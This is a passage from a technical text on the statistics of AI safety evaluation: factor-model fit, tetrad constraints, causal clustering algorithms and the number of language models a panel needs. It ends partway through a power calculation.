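The test of a factor model depends on its degrees of freedom, the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the model estimates to reproduce them. A one-factor model has 6 − 4 = 2 degrees of freedom with four metrics and 66 − 12 = 54 with twelve. With more degrees of freedom, the data can contradict the model in more ways.

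Let S be the observed correlation matrix and Σ the one that the fitted model implies. The usual measure of the discrepancy is

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − d

where |·| is the determinant and tr is the sum of the diagonal. F is zero when the matrices are identical. Multiplying it by n − 1 gives the chi-square statistic, χ². If the model is right and n is large, χ² averages about df, and an unusually large value counts against the model.

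Fitting one factor to B gives F = 0.100. If 50 models produced exactly these correlations, χ² would be 49 × 0.100 = 4.9 (p = 0.09), and the usual 5% test would not reject the one-factor model, even though it is wrong. With 100 models, χ² would be 9.9 (p = 0.007). Failing to reject one factor in a small panel is therefore weak support for it. In a huge panel, the test rejects almost any factor model, even if the discrepancies are trivial.

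Researchers therefore also report fit indices, which try to measure how wrong a model is regardless of sample size. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √( max(0, χ² − df) / (df (n − 1)) )

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the model against a baseline, marked 0, in which no tests correlate:

CFI = 1 − max(0, χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

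By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95 indicate good fit. As the number of AI models grows, the one-factor model of B approaches an RMSEA of 0.22 and a CFI of 0.91, so it misses the RMSEA cutoff by a wide margin but the CFI cutoff only narrowly.

### Why the cut-offs mislead

Hardy and colleagues point out that the conventional cut-offs come from simulations with 200 to 500 respondents and fewer than 30 indicators. Studies of language models often fall well outside that range.

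A factor model with few indicators has few degrees of freedom, which makes its RMSEA very noisy in small samples. Suppose one factor produces the scores on four tests, as in A, and a researcher measures 50 AI models. The RMSEA will exceed 0.06 about 31% of the time and 0.10 about 23% of the time by chance. With 1,000 AI models, it exceeds 0.06 only 1% of the time. Kenny, Kaniskan and McCoach (2015), in *The Performance of RMSEA in Models With Small Degrees of Freedom*, advise against computing fit indices for factor models with so few degrees of freedom and recommend looking for where the model is wrong instead.

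That advice works well for B. The best single factor has loadings of 0.88, 0.81, 0.45 and 0.39. It reproduces five of the six correlations to within 0.03, but it predicts a correlation of 0.17 between the two refusal tests, and the observed value is 0.42. The single factor is therefore the honesty factor, on which the refusal tests load only weakly. This is easy to see in the table of residual correlations but not from an RMSEA of 0.22.

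When there are few AI models, χ² runs too high even if the factor model is correct. Maurice Bartlett's standard correction replaces n − 1 with n − 1 − (2d + 5)/6 − 2k/3, where k is the number of factors. For 12 tests (d), 24 AI models (n) and one factor, this gives 17.5 instead of 23. Without the correction, a true one-factor model has an average χ² of about 71 on 54 degrees of freedom. The 5% test would reject it more than 40% of the time, and its RMSEA would typically be about 0.12, which is too high to pass the usual cut-offs.

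The fit indices also improve when tests are noisier, so replacing good tests with worse ones would appear to strengthen the case for one factor. If every loading in B shrinks by 30%, the two factors still correlate at 0.6, and one factor is still the wrong model. But all the correlations are smaller, so the discrepancies are too. The RMSEA falls from 0.22 to 0.09 and the CFI rises from 0.91 to 0.93.

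Kenny also warns against computing many indices and reporting whichever one makes the desired point. The indices in the safety study disagreed enough to allow this. For its eight benchmarks, CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, which favours three. RMSEA improved with each added factor but never reached the conventional cut-off. A three-factor exploratory model of eight tests has only 7 degrees of freedom, though, so missing the cut-off may not mean much. The researchers reported all the criteria and treated only the conclusion of "at least two" factors as firm, which seems about right.

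### Held-out likelihood

Models of individual answers allow a more direct check. The analyst estimates the question parameters from some of the language models, then computes the probability that the fitted model assigns to the answers of the remaining language models. The logarithm of this probability, summed over the remaining language models, is the held-out log-likelihood, and values closer to zero are better. An extra dimension that only fits noise won't improve it.

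The safety study compared item response models with one to four dimensions. The researchers split the language models into five groups, fitted the question parameters on four groups, and evaluated each item response model on the complete answer patterns of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been held out.

| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain over one fewer | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
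| 1 | −281,521 | | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 582,976 |

These totals cover about 677,000 answers and correspond to a geometric mean probability per answer of 0.660 with one dimension, 0.674 with two, 0.681 with three and 0.684 with four. The second dimension clearly helps, though one dimension already captures a good deal.

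The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter to the misfit on the data used for fitting, and lower is better. BIC was lowest with two dimensions. AIC, a similar criterion with a lighter penalty, kept improving up to four. Both are hard to trust here because there are so many parameters for so few language models, and neither criterion measures the fit on language models left out of the fitting.

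But the held-out models should not be close relatives of the models used for fitting. The study includes 36 models from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral. If the split is random, nearly every held-out model from Alibaba's Qwen family has close relatives in the fitting set, and a dimension that captures only what one family's models have in common will seem to generalise. Holding out whole families is a stricter test, and it would be useful to know whether the third dimension passes it.

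### The rival structures

A one-factor model can only win if it has competitors. Three others are standard. For a suite of 12 tests in four groups of three, such as honesty, refusal, jailbreak resistance and acceptance of correction, they compare as follows:

| Structure | What it says | Estimated quantities | df |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | Each test depends on the same factor and nothing else in common | 12 | 54 |
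| Correlated factors | Each group has its own factor, and the factors may correlate in any pattern | 18 | 48 |
| Higher-order | Each group has its own factor, and those factors correlate only because they depend on a general one | 16 | 50 |
| Bifactor | Each test depends directly on a general factor and also on a separate factor for its group | 24 | 42 |

B can be written as a higher-order model. If the honesty and refusal factors each load √0.6 ≈ 0.77 on a general factor, they correlate at 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6. But with only two groups, the data don't require these loadings, since loadings of 0.6 and 1 would give the same correlation. With three groups, a higher-order model has three loadings to fit three correlations between the factors, so it usually fits exactly as well as a model with correlated factors. The general factor makes a testable prediction about those correlations only when there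 are four or more groups.

The higher-order model is a restricted bifactor model. Its general factor affects the tests only through the group factors, so the ratio of general to group-specific loading must be the same for every test within a group. In B that ratio is √(0.6/0.4), or 1.22, for every test. A bifactor model estimates both loadings freely, so one jailbreak test could measure almost only general safety and another almost only jailbreak resistance. Its general and group factors are normally set to be uncorrelated.

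Omega hierarchical (ωₕ) measures how much of the variance in the total score comes from the general factor. It is

ωₕ = (sum of the general loadings)² / (variance of the summed scores)

For standardised tests, the denominator of ωₕ is the sum of every entry in the correlation matrix. In A, the general loadings add up to 3.0 and the entries to 10.7, so ωₕ = 3.0²/10.7 = 0.84. In B, with the equal split above, the general loadings are 0.77 times as large as in A. They add up to 2.32 and the entries to 8.93, so ωₕ = 2.32²/8.93 = 0.60. Alpha for B was higher, at 0.74, because alpha also counts variance that only some of the tests share.

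Omega hierarchical is more informative than alpha, but interpreting it requires assuming that there is a general factor. If the bifactor model is wrong, that factor may not exist. Ilić and Gignac report an ωₕ of 0.94 for their ability tests, from a bifactor model with one narrower factor and three extra correlations between individual tests. They added one of those correlations after the software indicated that it would improve the fit. This is common, but it means they used the same data to revise the model and to test it. Testing it on a new set of language models would be fairer.

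### Why bifactor models usually win

A bifactor model will often fit the scores best, but this is weaker evidence for a general factor than it looks. Real scores always contain small stray correlations, which can come from two tests with similar wording or a group of models that share training data. A one-factor model can't account for these correlations, but a bifactor model gives each test a second loading that can absorb them, whatever their source. Strauss and Preacher describe how data clustered in groups can be mistaken for a bifactor structure, which matters for language models because model families are such clusters.

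Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, fitted several models to 1,000 random data sets to measure how flexible the models were. The bifactor model tended to fit the random data well, but a one-dimensional model did not, even though it had one more free parameter.

In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues later drew 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables. A bifactor model with three group factors met their fit threshold on 41.7% of the matrices, one with four on 35.0% and one with five on 29.6%. All three models had 48 free parameters, so the number of parameters cannot explain the difference. The arrangement of the groups can explain it, because 35 of the 120 pairs of variables share a group factor when there are three groups, but only 18 do when there are five.

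Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bader and Moshagen concluded from a larger simulation that the bifactor model's advantage comes from its extra parameters, which RMSEA already adjusts for. Bonifay and colleagues object that the earlier simulation used only matrices with positive correlations and discarded many cases where the software failed to find a solution. Bader and Moshagen's restriction seems reasonable for a suite in which all the tests correlate positively, but the wider set of matrices better matches a suite that includes over-refusal tests, which can correlate negatively with the rest.

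Hardy and colleagues tried a control that anyone can copy. They repeatedly sampled questions from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and fitted the rival structures, then shuffled which question belonged to which benchmark and fitted them again. The one-factor model had an average CFI of 0.76. The bifactor model reached 0.84 with the true labels and still 0.80 with the shuffled ones. So nearly half of its advantage did not depend on having the right groups. (Some of that may be real structure that cuts across the benchmarks, as Hardy and colleagues suggest.)

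They also checked predictions of held-out answers, using the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. A version of the bifactor model with correlated group factors had the best CFI, 0.89, but scored only 0.77 on prediction, against 0.95 for the ordinary bifactor model. A model with six completely unrelated factors also scored 0.95, despite a CFI of 0.34, so a high prediction score is not enough reason to prefer a model. The score evidently depends on predicting each benchmark well and shows little about how the benchmarks relate to one another.

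### What would count against one factor

Finding a second factor refutes the claim that one factor explains the correlations, but a general factor can coexist with several narrower ones. The clearest evidence for narrower factors would be that tests in the same group still correlate after the analyst removes the general factor, and that the same groups reappear in model families not used to fit the model. A bifactor model's better fit to the original data is not enough to establish them.

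The weaker claim, that a general factor runs through all the tests, fails if some group of tests barely loads on it, which the correlations between factors can show. In the safety study, refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but at 0.01 with truthfulness. In a higher-order model, each of these correlations is the product of the two factors' loadings on the general factor. Loadings can't exceed 1, so refusal strictness must load at least 0.65 to produce the first correlation, and truthfulness can then load at most 0.01/0.65, or about 0.015. Any general factor that explained the correlation between refusal strictness and contextual harm in that suite would therefore be almost unrelated to truthfulness.

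Between those extremes, a general factor is useful to the extent that it lets an evaluator infer one behaviour from another. In A, the first honesty test accounts for 40% of the variance in the first refusal test (0.63²), compared with 14% in B (0.378²). An analyst could report a general factor in both cases, but skipping the refusal tests would be much riskier in B.

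## Using four-way correlation constraints and causal graphs

The eigenvalues of matrix B pointed to one factor, but three multiplications are enough to find the second. Under the one-factor model every correlation is a product of two loadings, rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. Four tests can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations within the pairs gives

r₁₂r₃₄ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₃λ₄)

r₁₃r₂₄ = (λ₁λ₃)(λ₂λ₄)

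r₁₄r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₄)(λ₂λ₃)

The same four loadings appear on the right of each line, so all three products must be equal. Each equality is a tetrad constraint. Any two of these constraints imply the third, so only two are independent, which matches the model's two degrees of freedom.

| | r₁₂r₃₄ | r₁₃r₂₄ | r₁₄r₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A (one factor) | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 |
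| Matrix B (two factors) | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.378 × 0.288 = 0.1089 | 0.324 × 0.336 = 0.1089 |

In B, one equality holds and two fail. Every correlation between an honesty test and a refusal test includes the correlation between the two factors, 0.6, as a multiplier. The last two products each multiply two such correlations, so they are 0.6² = 0.36 times the first. An analyst who didn't know the factor correlation could calculate it as √(0.1089/0.3024) = 0.6.

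Each product contains every test once, so rescaling a score, reversing it or adding noise to it multiplies all three products by the same number. Shrinking every loading in B by 30% made the RMSEA look much better but left the ratio of the products at 0.36. The gap between them did shrink, from 0.19 to 0.05, so detecting it takes more models. The equalities also hold if researchers happen to select models within a narrow range of η, because all the covariances then fall in proportion. However, tetrads can't show whether the loadings are positive, which a general alignment factor also requires.

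### Which graphs satisfy the constraints

In a linear causal graph without loops, two tests can correlate only if a trek connects them. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) defines a trek as a pair of directed paths that start at the same node and end at the two variables. In A, every trek between tests runs through η.

The correlations between tests {1, 2} and tests {3, 4} form a 2×2 block with rows (r₁₃, r₁₄) and (r₂₃, r₂₄). The tetrad constraint holds when the block's determinant, r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃, is zero, which means that the rows are proportional and the block has rank 1. In general, the rank is at most the number of nodes needed to block every trek between the two groups. In B, blocking the honesty factor cuts all treks from honesty tests to refusal tests, so this block has rank 1. If we regroup the tests as {1, 3} and {2, 4}, we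 have to block the honesty factor to separate tests 1 and 2 and the refusal factor to separate tests 3 and 4. This grouping therefore needs two nodes, and its tetrad constraint fails.

Different graphs can satisfy the same constraints. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, note that all three equalities hold when four tests share one latent cause, and also when three tests share one and the fourth has another. Suppose tests 1 to 3 measure honesty with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, test 4 measures refusal with a loading of 0.6, and the factors again correlate at 0.6. Test 4 then correlates with the others at 0.324, 0.288 and 0.252, and the products are

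0.72 × 0.252 = 0.63 × 0.288 = 0.56 × 0.324 = 0.1814

A one-factor model fits perfectly here and gives the refusal test a loading of 0.36. We need another refusal test to expose the second factor. If its loading is 0.5, tests 1 and 2 with the two refusal tests give products of 0.216, 0.078 and 0.078.

A similar ambiguity arises when a suite has one test for each of four behaviours. If each behaviour has its own factor, and those factors correlate only because they depend on a general one, the four tests still obey the product rule. Four such tests are therefore a sensible way to check for a general factor, but they can't show whether narrower factors lie between it and the tests. With one test for each behaviour, the invented scores of models A to F give products of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.31. These fit neither a single factor nor two pairs, though six models are too few to settle much.

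Sampling error keeps the products of correlations from matching exactly in real data. Confirmatory tetrad analysis uses a chi-square test to check whether the tetrads that should be zero under a given graph are zero to within that error, without estimating any loadings. *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions* applied this test to a health questionnaire to see whether its items were effects or causes of health. Effects of a single latent variable must have zero tetrads, but its causes need not. A failed test therefore counts against the reflective reading of a safety suite, in which the metrics are effects of one latent factor, but a passed test doesn't establish that reading.

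Twelve benchmarks form 495 quartets with two constraints each, or 990 constraints in total, but a one-factor model of twelve benchmarks has only 54 degrees of freedom. Most of the constraints are therefore redundant, and some will fail by chance. It is better to choose a few quartets in advance, based on the groups of benchmarks that a rival theory predicts, than to test them all.

### Searching for clusters

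When there is no rival theory to suggest the groups, an algorithm can look for them. FindOneFactorClusters (FOFC), which Kummerfeld and Ramsey published in 2016, searches for sets of tests that share one latent cause. Wang (2020), in *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types*, describes the steps:

1. Take every set of three tests and add each remaining test in turn. If all three tetrad equalities hold whichever test is the fourth, the three form a pure triple.
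2. Merge pure triples that overlap into larger clusters.
3. Keep the largest cluster, discard any other cluster that shares a test with it, and repeat with what remains.

The first step uses the ambiguity about the fourth test to find pure triples, which are sets of three tests that satisfy the constraints whichever fourth test is added. Three honesty tests qualify, whether the fourth measures honesty or refusal. Two honesty tests and one refusal test don't, because they violate the constraints when the fourth is another refusal test. With three honesty tests and three refusal tests, only 2 of the 20 possible triples are pure, and these are the correct groups. For matrix A, the algorithm would return one cluster of four tests. For matrix B, it would return nothing, because each factor has only two tests.

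A bifactor model is harder for FOFC because each test depends on two factors, in proportions that differ between tests, so the triples fail. *GFFC*, a manual page for the causal-discovery program Tetrad, describes a search that extends the idea to larger blocks. If two factors lie behind each test, the 3 × 3 determinants are zero and a cluster needs six tests; with three factors, a cluster needs eight.

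Such searches are guaranteed to find the right clusters only if several assumptions hold. The tests must depend linearly on their factors. Silva and colleagues' method allows nonlinear relations among the factors themselves, but it also needs at least three pure indicators for each factor, meaning tests with only one latent cause and no other link to the rest. The last assumption is faithfulness, which rules out accidental cancellation. For example, a shared judge might raise r₁₂ in matrix A from 0.72 to 0.80 while something else lowers r₃₄ from 0.42 to 0.378. Their product would still be 0.3024, so all the equalities would hold despite the two extra causes.

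Real suites contain impure tests, such as two jailbreak benchmarks that share prompts, and purification removes them. In one of Silva and colleagues' examples, two of the seven indicators have more than one latent cause, two others have a connection that bypasses their latent causes, and the purified model keeps four indicators. Removing tests is reasonable when the goal is to measure a factor, but it can mislead someone testing whether a general factor exists, because dropping every test that breaks the pattern leaves a set that fits one factor. The analyst should report which tests the algorithm dropped and check the remaining cluster on new models.

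The results also depend on the size of the panel. Silva and colleagues ran their simulations with 1,000 and 5,000 observations, and they warn that a long sequence of tetrad tests limits confidence in the output. Tetrad's manual page for the algorithm, *FOFC*, lists highly correlated factors and weak loadings as further problems. For example, if two factors correlate at 0.9, the ratio of the products is 0.81, which is hard to tell from 1.

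### Pass-or-fail scores and nonlinear relations

Tetrads are computed from correlations, so a nonlinear relation between the factor and the scores can break the equalities even when only one factor exists. The simplest case is a pass/fail score. If each test in matrix A splits the models at the median, a correlation of ρ becomes (2/π) arcsin ρ. The three products are then 0.141, 0.138 and 0.137. With a large enough panel of models, a statistical test would reject their equality, but the differences are small.

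Wang's 2020 paper shows that the tetrad equalities stay roughly true when the underlying correlations are moderate and the pass marks lie within about one standard deviation of the mean, which for safety questions means that between about 16% and 84% of models pass. Many refusal prompts fall outside this range, so tetrad tests are usually more reliable on benchmark averages than on single answers, provided the averages aren't at the ceiling too.

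In 2026 a nonlinear version of the test appeared. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, replace the block of correlations with a block of second derivatives. Let p be the joint probability density of two groups of scores, a and b. The entries of the new block are

Hᵢⱼ = ∂² log p / ∂aᵢ ∂bⱼ

If the groups are independent, log p is a sum of one term per group, so every entry of the block is zero. If one latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the groups, the block has rank at most 1, under a condition described below. More generally, the rank is at most the number of latent variables that separate the groups. For linear models with normally distributed variables, the rule reduces to the tetrad constraint.

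The condition requires the derivative of each group's log-density given the latent variable z, taken with respect to the scores, to be linear in z. The scores can still be nonlinear in z. For example, if x = exp(z + ε) with standard normal noise ε, the derivative of the log-density is (z − log x − 1)/x, which is linear in z for any fixed x. When the condition holds only approximately, the error is small if the noise is low or the curvature is moderate.

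Li and colleagues put their rank test inside FOFC and then looked for causal relations among the factors it found. On simulated data with five kinds of nonlinearity, they recovered these relations with an average F1 of 0.974. The best competing method reached 0.442, and a version that used ordinary tetrads reached 0.101.

The gain is large, but all the simulated tests were pure. The proof that the method recovers the causal relations also assumes that the clustering step has succeeded. The smallest sample had 200 observations, more than the 24 or 134 models in the safety studies described so far. The method also needs a smooth density, which scores piled up at 100% don't have.

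### Mutual influence can satisfy every tetrad

Satisfying every tetrad doesn't prove that a common cause exists. The mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues, in which abilities help one another develop, gives a counterexample. Take a simplified version with four behaviours. Each has a starting level kᵢ, and the starting levels are independent with variance 1, so nothing is common to them. Each behaviour then settles at its own starting level plus a fraction c of the other three behaviours:

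xᵢ = kᵢ + c × (sum of the other x's)

With c = 0.2, solving the four equations gives

xᵢ = 1.25 kᵢ + 0.417 × (sum of the other k's)

Every behaviour has a variance of 1.25² + 3 × 0.417² = 2.083. Every pair has a covariance of 2 × 1.25 × 0.417 + 2 × 0.417² = 1.389. All six correlations are therefore 1.389/2.083 = 0.667, and the three tetrad products are all 0.444.

A one-factor model with loadings of 0.816 reproduces these correlations exactly. The first component explains 75% of the variance, Cronbach's alpha is 0.89, and FOFC would return the four behaviours as one pure cluster. Testing more AI models wouldn't help distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same correlation matrix. The scores violate the assumption that indicators have no direct effects on one another, but nobody can detect this from the correlations.

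The counterexample needs a special pattern of influences. Suppose behaviours 1 and 2 influence each other at 0.3, as do behaviours 3 and 4, while all other influences are 0.15. The total influence on each behaviour is the same as before, but the correlations are 0.719 within each pair and 0.623 across pairs. The products are 0.52, 0.39 and 0.39, the pattern expected from two factors that correlate at 0.87. *Exploratory graph analysis*, an article on counting dimensions with networks, notes that tightly connected clusters in a network can produce data comparable to those from latent variables. Mutual influence can therefore imitate either one factor or several.

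Behaviours that influence one another would satisfy every tetrad only if the influences happened to have the right proportions, so a good tetrad result in a large panel makes mutualism less likely. In a panel of a few dozen models, though, sampling error would often hide a difference like the one between 0.52 and 0.39. Experiments that change one behaviour at a time can avoid this problem.

General capability and a developer's safety budget can pass too, because the equalities don't identify the node behind the correlations.

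### The base model as a common cause

The node might also be the base model, the network that developers train on large amounts of text before fine-tuning it into a product. Suppose half the models in a panel come from one base model and half from another. Suppose also that the four tests are uncorrelated among models with the same base, but one group's average is two within-group standard deviations higher on every test. In the pooled data, all the correlations are then 0.5, all the tetrad products are 0.25, and the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance. If we subtract each base model's group average from the scores of the models built on it, the correlations disappear.

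Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 4,576 models and six ability benchmarks, and traced 3,360 of the models to a base model. The first principal component explained 63% of the variance among descendants of Qwen2.5-14B and 91% among descendants of Gemma-2-9B. The figure for the whole leaderboard, 76%, does not show this difference.

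Jin and colleagues then tried to recover a causal graph among latent abilities. They assumed that three latent factors determine the benchmark scores linearly and in the same way for every base model. They also assumed that the causal arrows among the factors are the same for every base model but can differ in strength. These differences in strength provide information about the arrows' directions that a single correlation matrix lacks.

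Their algorithm first applies independent component analysis to each base model's descendants, which looks for weighted sums of the scores that are statistically independent. This works only if the underlying sources are not normally distributed. The algorithm then tries every way of matching the sources across base models and putting them in causal order. It keeps the arrangement whose implied sources are closest to independent, as measured by an inexactness score that is zero for a perfect fit.

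The best result, 0.04, came from the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 together with the 8B versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. The first factor tracked BBH and MMLU-Pro, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general ability. The second tracked IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the third was almost identical to the score on hard MATH problems. The main arrows ran from general ability to instruction following and from instruction following to mathematics. The second arrow's weight was about 0.3 for the Llama models and 0.55 to 0.6 for the Qwen models.

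As a check, they fine-tuned models on IFEval and looked for gains in mathematics:

| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.32 |

Jin and colleagues take the gains in mathematics as support for the arrow, along with larger gains in models that developers had tuned to follow instructions. But the direct experiment looks weak, because Llama's instruction score quadrupled with no change in mathematics, and the Qwen gains were small. The models were trained on IFEval's own prompts, so they may have learned to do well on that test more than to follow instructions in general, which would explain why little else improved. The developers' instruction-tuned models may also have had mathematical training, even though the comparison left out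 those that specialise in it.

The graph also depends on which models are included. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models, the first factor changed from general ability to a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills, although the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. When they removed fine-tuned models that performed worse than their base models, the inexactness rose to between 0.05 and 0.13. They describe the overall pattern as unchanged, but each of the three possible arrows then had a positive weight for some base models and a negative weight for others, which is hard to reconcile with a stable causal explanation.

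The method is also limited because it assumes a causal relation between every pair of factors, so it always produces an ordering. On an older version of the leaderboard, the first factor aligned with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the arrows ran from truthfulness to general reasoning to mathematics. Among mathematics exams, the method placed college level before elementary level, which Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive. The case for controlling for the base model seems much stronger than for any particular arrow.

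### Tetrads and safety scores

It is unclear whether anyone has published a tetrad test on AI safety scores. Latent-variable studies of safety have used other methods. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used the methods described in the previous section. BenchMIRT, an analysis by the research institute Ai2, applied item response theory to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite.

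A tetrad test would take little extra work, since it needs only the correlation matrix. It would be most informative for a suite with at least three separately built tests of each behaviour, which lets the analyst form quartets with two tests from each of two behaviours. The analyst should compute the correlation products twice, once from the raw scores and once after subtracting each base model's average. If the equalities hold only in the raw scores, differences between base models are a likely reason. Subtracting the averages is practical only when several models share each base, and the developers of many frontier models don't disclose the base.

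## How many models are needed

A tetrad test needs only a correlation matrix, but that matrix is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how many language models were scored. Each model contributes one row to the table of scores, however many prompts it answers, so a study that runs 24 models on 10,000 prompts has a sample size of 24.

More prompts make each score less noisy. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't noise, and the observed correlation between two tests is, on average, the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test's items into random halves and correlating the half-scores. Every test with many items had a reliability of at least 0.96. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.96 and their true correlation is 0.50,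 the observed correlation will average 0.48, so unlimited prompts would raise it by 0.02.

The error from having few models is much larger. The standard error of a correlation, meaning the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is about (1 − r²)/√(n − 1) for n independent models and a true correlation of r. With 24 models and a true correlation of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.16, and adding more prompts does not reduce it.

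Extra items are worth adding when a test has very few. The audit's misalignment measure had only two scenarios, blackmail and leaking, and its reliability was 0.70. Doubling the number of scenarios should raise that to 2 × 0.70/(1 + 0.70), or 0.82.

Confidence intervals computed by resampling the prompts measure how much the results would change with different prompts, which in the audit was very little. They don't measure how much the results would change with different models.

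Behaviour geneticists face almost the same situation. *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research* (Preacher and MacCallum, 2002) discusses studies of inbred animal strains, where each score is an average over many animals of one strain. The averages are precise, but the sample size is the number of strains, usually under 30 and sometimes under 10.

### Why fixed rules fail

Textbooks on factor analysis give different minimum sample sizes. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999) collected recommendations of 100, 200, 250 and 500 people, and ratios ranging from 3 to 10 people per test. Some AI researchers have adopted the lowest fixed number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats more than 100 models as necessary for a valid factor analysis.

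MacCallum and colleagues argue that no fixed sample size is right for every study, because the size needed depends on the communalities. Even if the ε terms of different tests are uncorrelated across all possible models, they will correlate by chance in any sample. With 24 models, a typical chance correlation is about 0.21.

Chance correlations between the ε terms shift the correlations between tests more when the ε terms are larger. If two tests have communalities of 0.8, ε makes up 20% of the variance of each, and a chance correlation of 0.21 between their ε terms shifts the correlation between the tests by 0.2 × 0.21, or 0.04. If the communalities are 0.3, the shift is 0.7 × 0.21, or 0.15, in a correlation that would otherwise be 0.30.

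To see how this works out in practice, MacCallum and colleagues simulated 3,600 samples of 60 to 400 people. They varied the communalities, the number of tests (10 or 20) and the number of factors (three or seven), then measured how closely the estimated loadings matched the true ones. Communality had the largest effect. Their guidelines amount to the following:

| Communalities | Factors and tests | Sample needed to recover the loadings |
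|---|---|---|
| All above about 0.6 | Well-determined factors | Can be well below 100 |
| Around 0.5 | Few factors, each with several tests | 100 to 200 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few factors, six or seven tests each | Well over 100 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few factors, three or four tests each | At least 300 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Many weakly determined factors | Well over 500 |

Small samples also produced impossible results, such as the honesty loading of 1.26 in the table of models A to F. With 60 people, 20 tests and seven factors, only 40% of analyses gave a usable solution when communalities were high, and only 4% when they were low.

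Very small samples can work under good conditions. Preacher and MacCallum simulated samples of 10 to 50 with communalities of 0.8 to 0.9 and mostly recovered the loadings well, although accuracy fell sharply below about 20. *Exploratory factor analysis with small sample sizes* (De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa, 2009) found that samples well below 50 can suffice if loadings are high, factors are few and each factor has many tests. But a small panel limits the choice of method, because when the tests outnumber the language models, the correlation matrix has no inverse and the analyst can't compute the usual χ² or RMSEA.

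These results suggest that safety suites need larger samples of models than capability suites. In the neuropsychological study, all ten ability benchmarks loaded above 0.76, so their communalities were at least 0.58, and fewer than 100 independent models would probably have been enough to estimate the loadings. In the agent-safety audit, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. If a single factor with equal loadings produced that correlation, the communalities would also be 0.22, and the guidelines would call for hundreds of models. The audit had only 18 models with scores on all three of its main benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues sensibly declined to claim any factor.

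### Counting factors takes more models

MacCallum and colleagues told the software the correct number of factors in every run. They expected that samples good enough to recover the loadings would also be good enough to identify the number of factors, but they didn't test this. Someone testing whether safety scores have one factor or two doesn't know the number in advance, so the guidelines are best read as minimums.

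The number of models needed depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects a misfit of a given size. *Power as a function of communality in factor analysis* (Schönemann, 1981) reports that, at realistic communalities, the χ² test had almost no power with 30 people and still had poor power with 100. The paper was a response to a report that the test has considerable power even with a sample of 10. That report relied on a simulation with communalities far above those in 20 years of published factor analyses.

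Analysts can plan for power with the RMSEA. If a factor model's true RMSEA is R, the average χ² exceeds df by about

δ = (n − 1) × df × R²

A common target is an 80% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that the RMSEA is at most 0.05 when it is really 0.08. This takes about 3,500 language models for a one-factor model of four tests (df = 2), but about 200 with twelve tests (df = 54). Adding well-chosen tests is often an easier way to gain power than adding language models. Even with twelve tests, the chance of detecting this misfit is only about 12% with 24 language models, 22% with 50 and 59% with 134.

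Small panels can also make a correct factor model look bad. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, fitted three factors to 29 language models' scores on 27 tasks. The RMSEA was 0.26 and the CFI 0.70, which they attributed to the small sample. Bartlett's correction gives a rough check. For this design it replaces n − 1 = 28 with about 16, which implies that a correct three-factor model would show an uncorrected RMSEA of about 0.16. The small sample could therefore account for much of the misfit but perhaps not all of it. (The correction is itself unreliable when there are almost as many tasks as models.)

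The estimates were also imprecise. The correlation between Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and reasoning factors was 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.73. That range is consistent with anything from nearly separate abilities to a strong general factor.

### The power to find a second factor in matrix B

Matrix B's two factors correlate at 0.6, and the difference between its unequal tetrad products is

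t = r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = 0.3024 − 0.1089 = 0.1935

A one-factor model predicts zero. To find out how many models it takes to distinguish 0.1935 from zero, we need the standard error of t. The delta method obtains it by asking how much t changes when each correlation is slightly off. Multiplying each error by its effect on t gives

error in t ≈ 0.42 e₁₂ + 0.72 e₃₄ − 0.288 e₁₃ − 0.378 e₂₄

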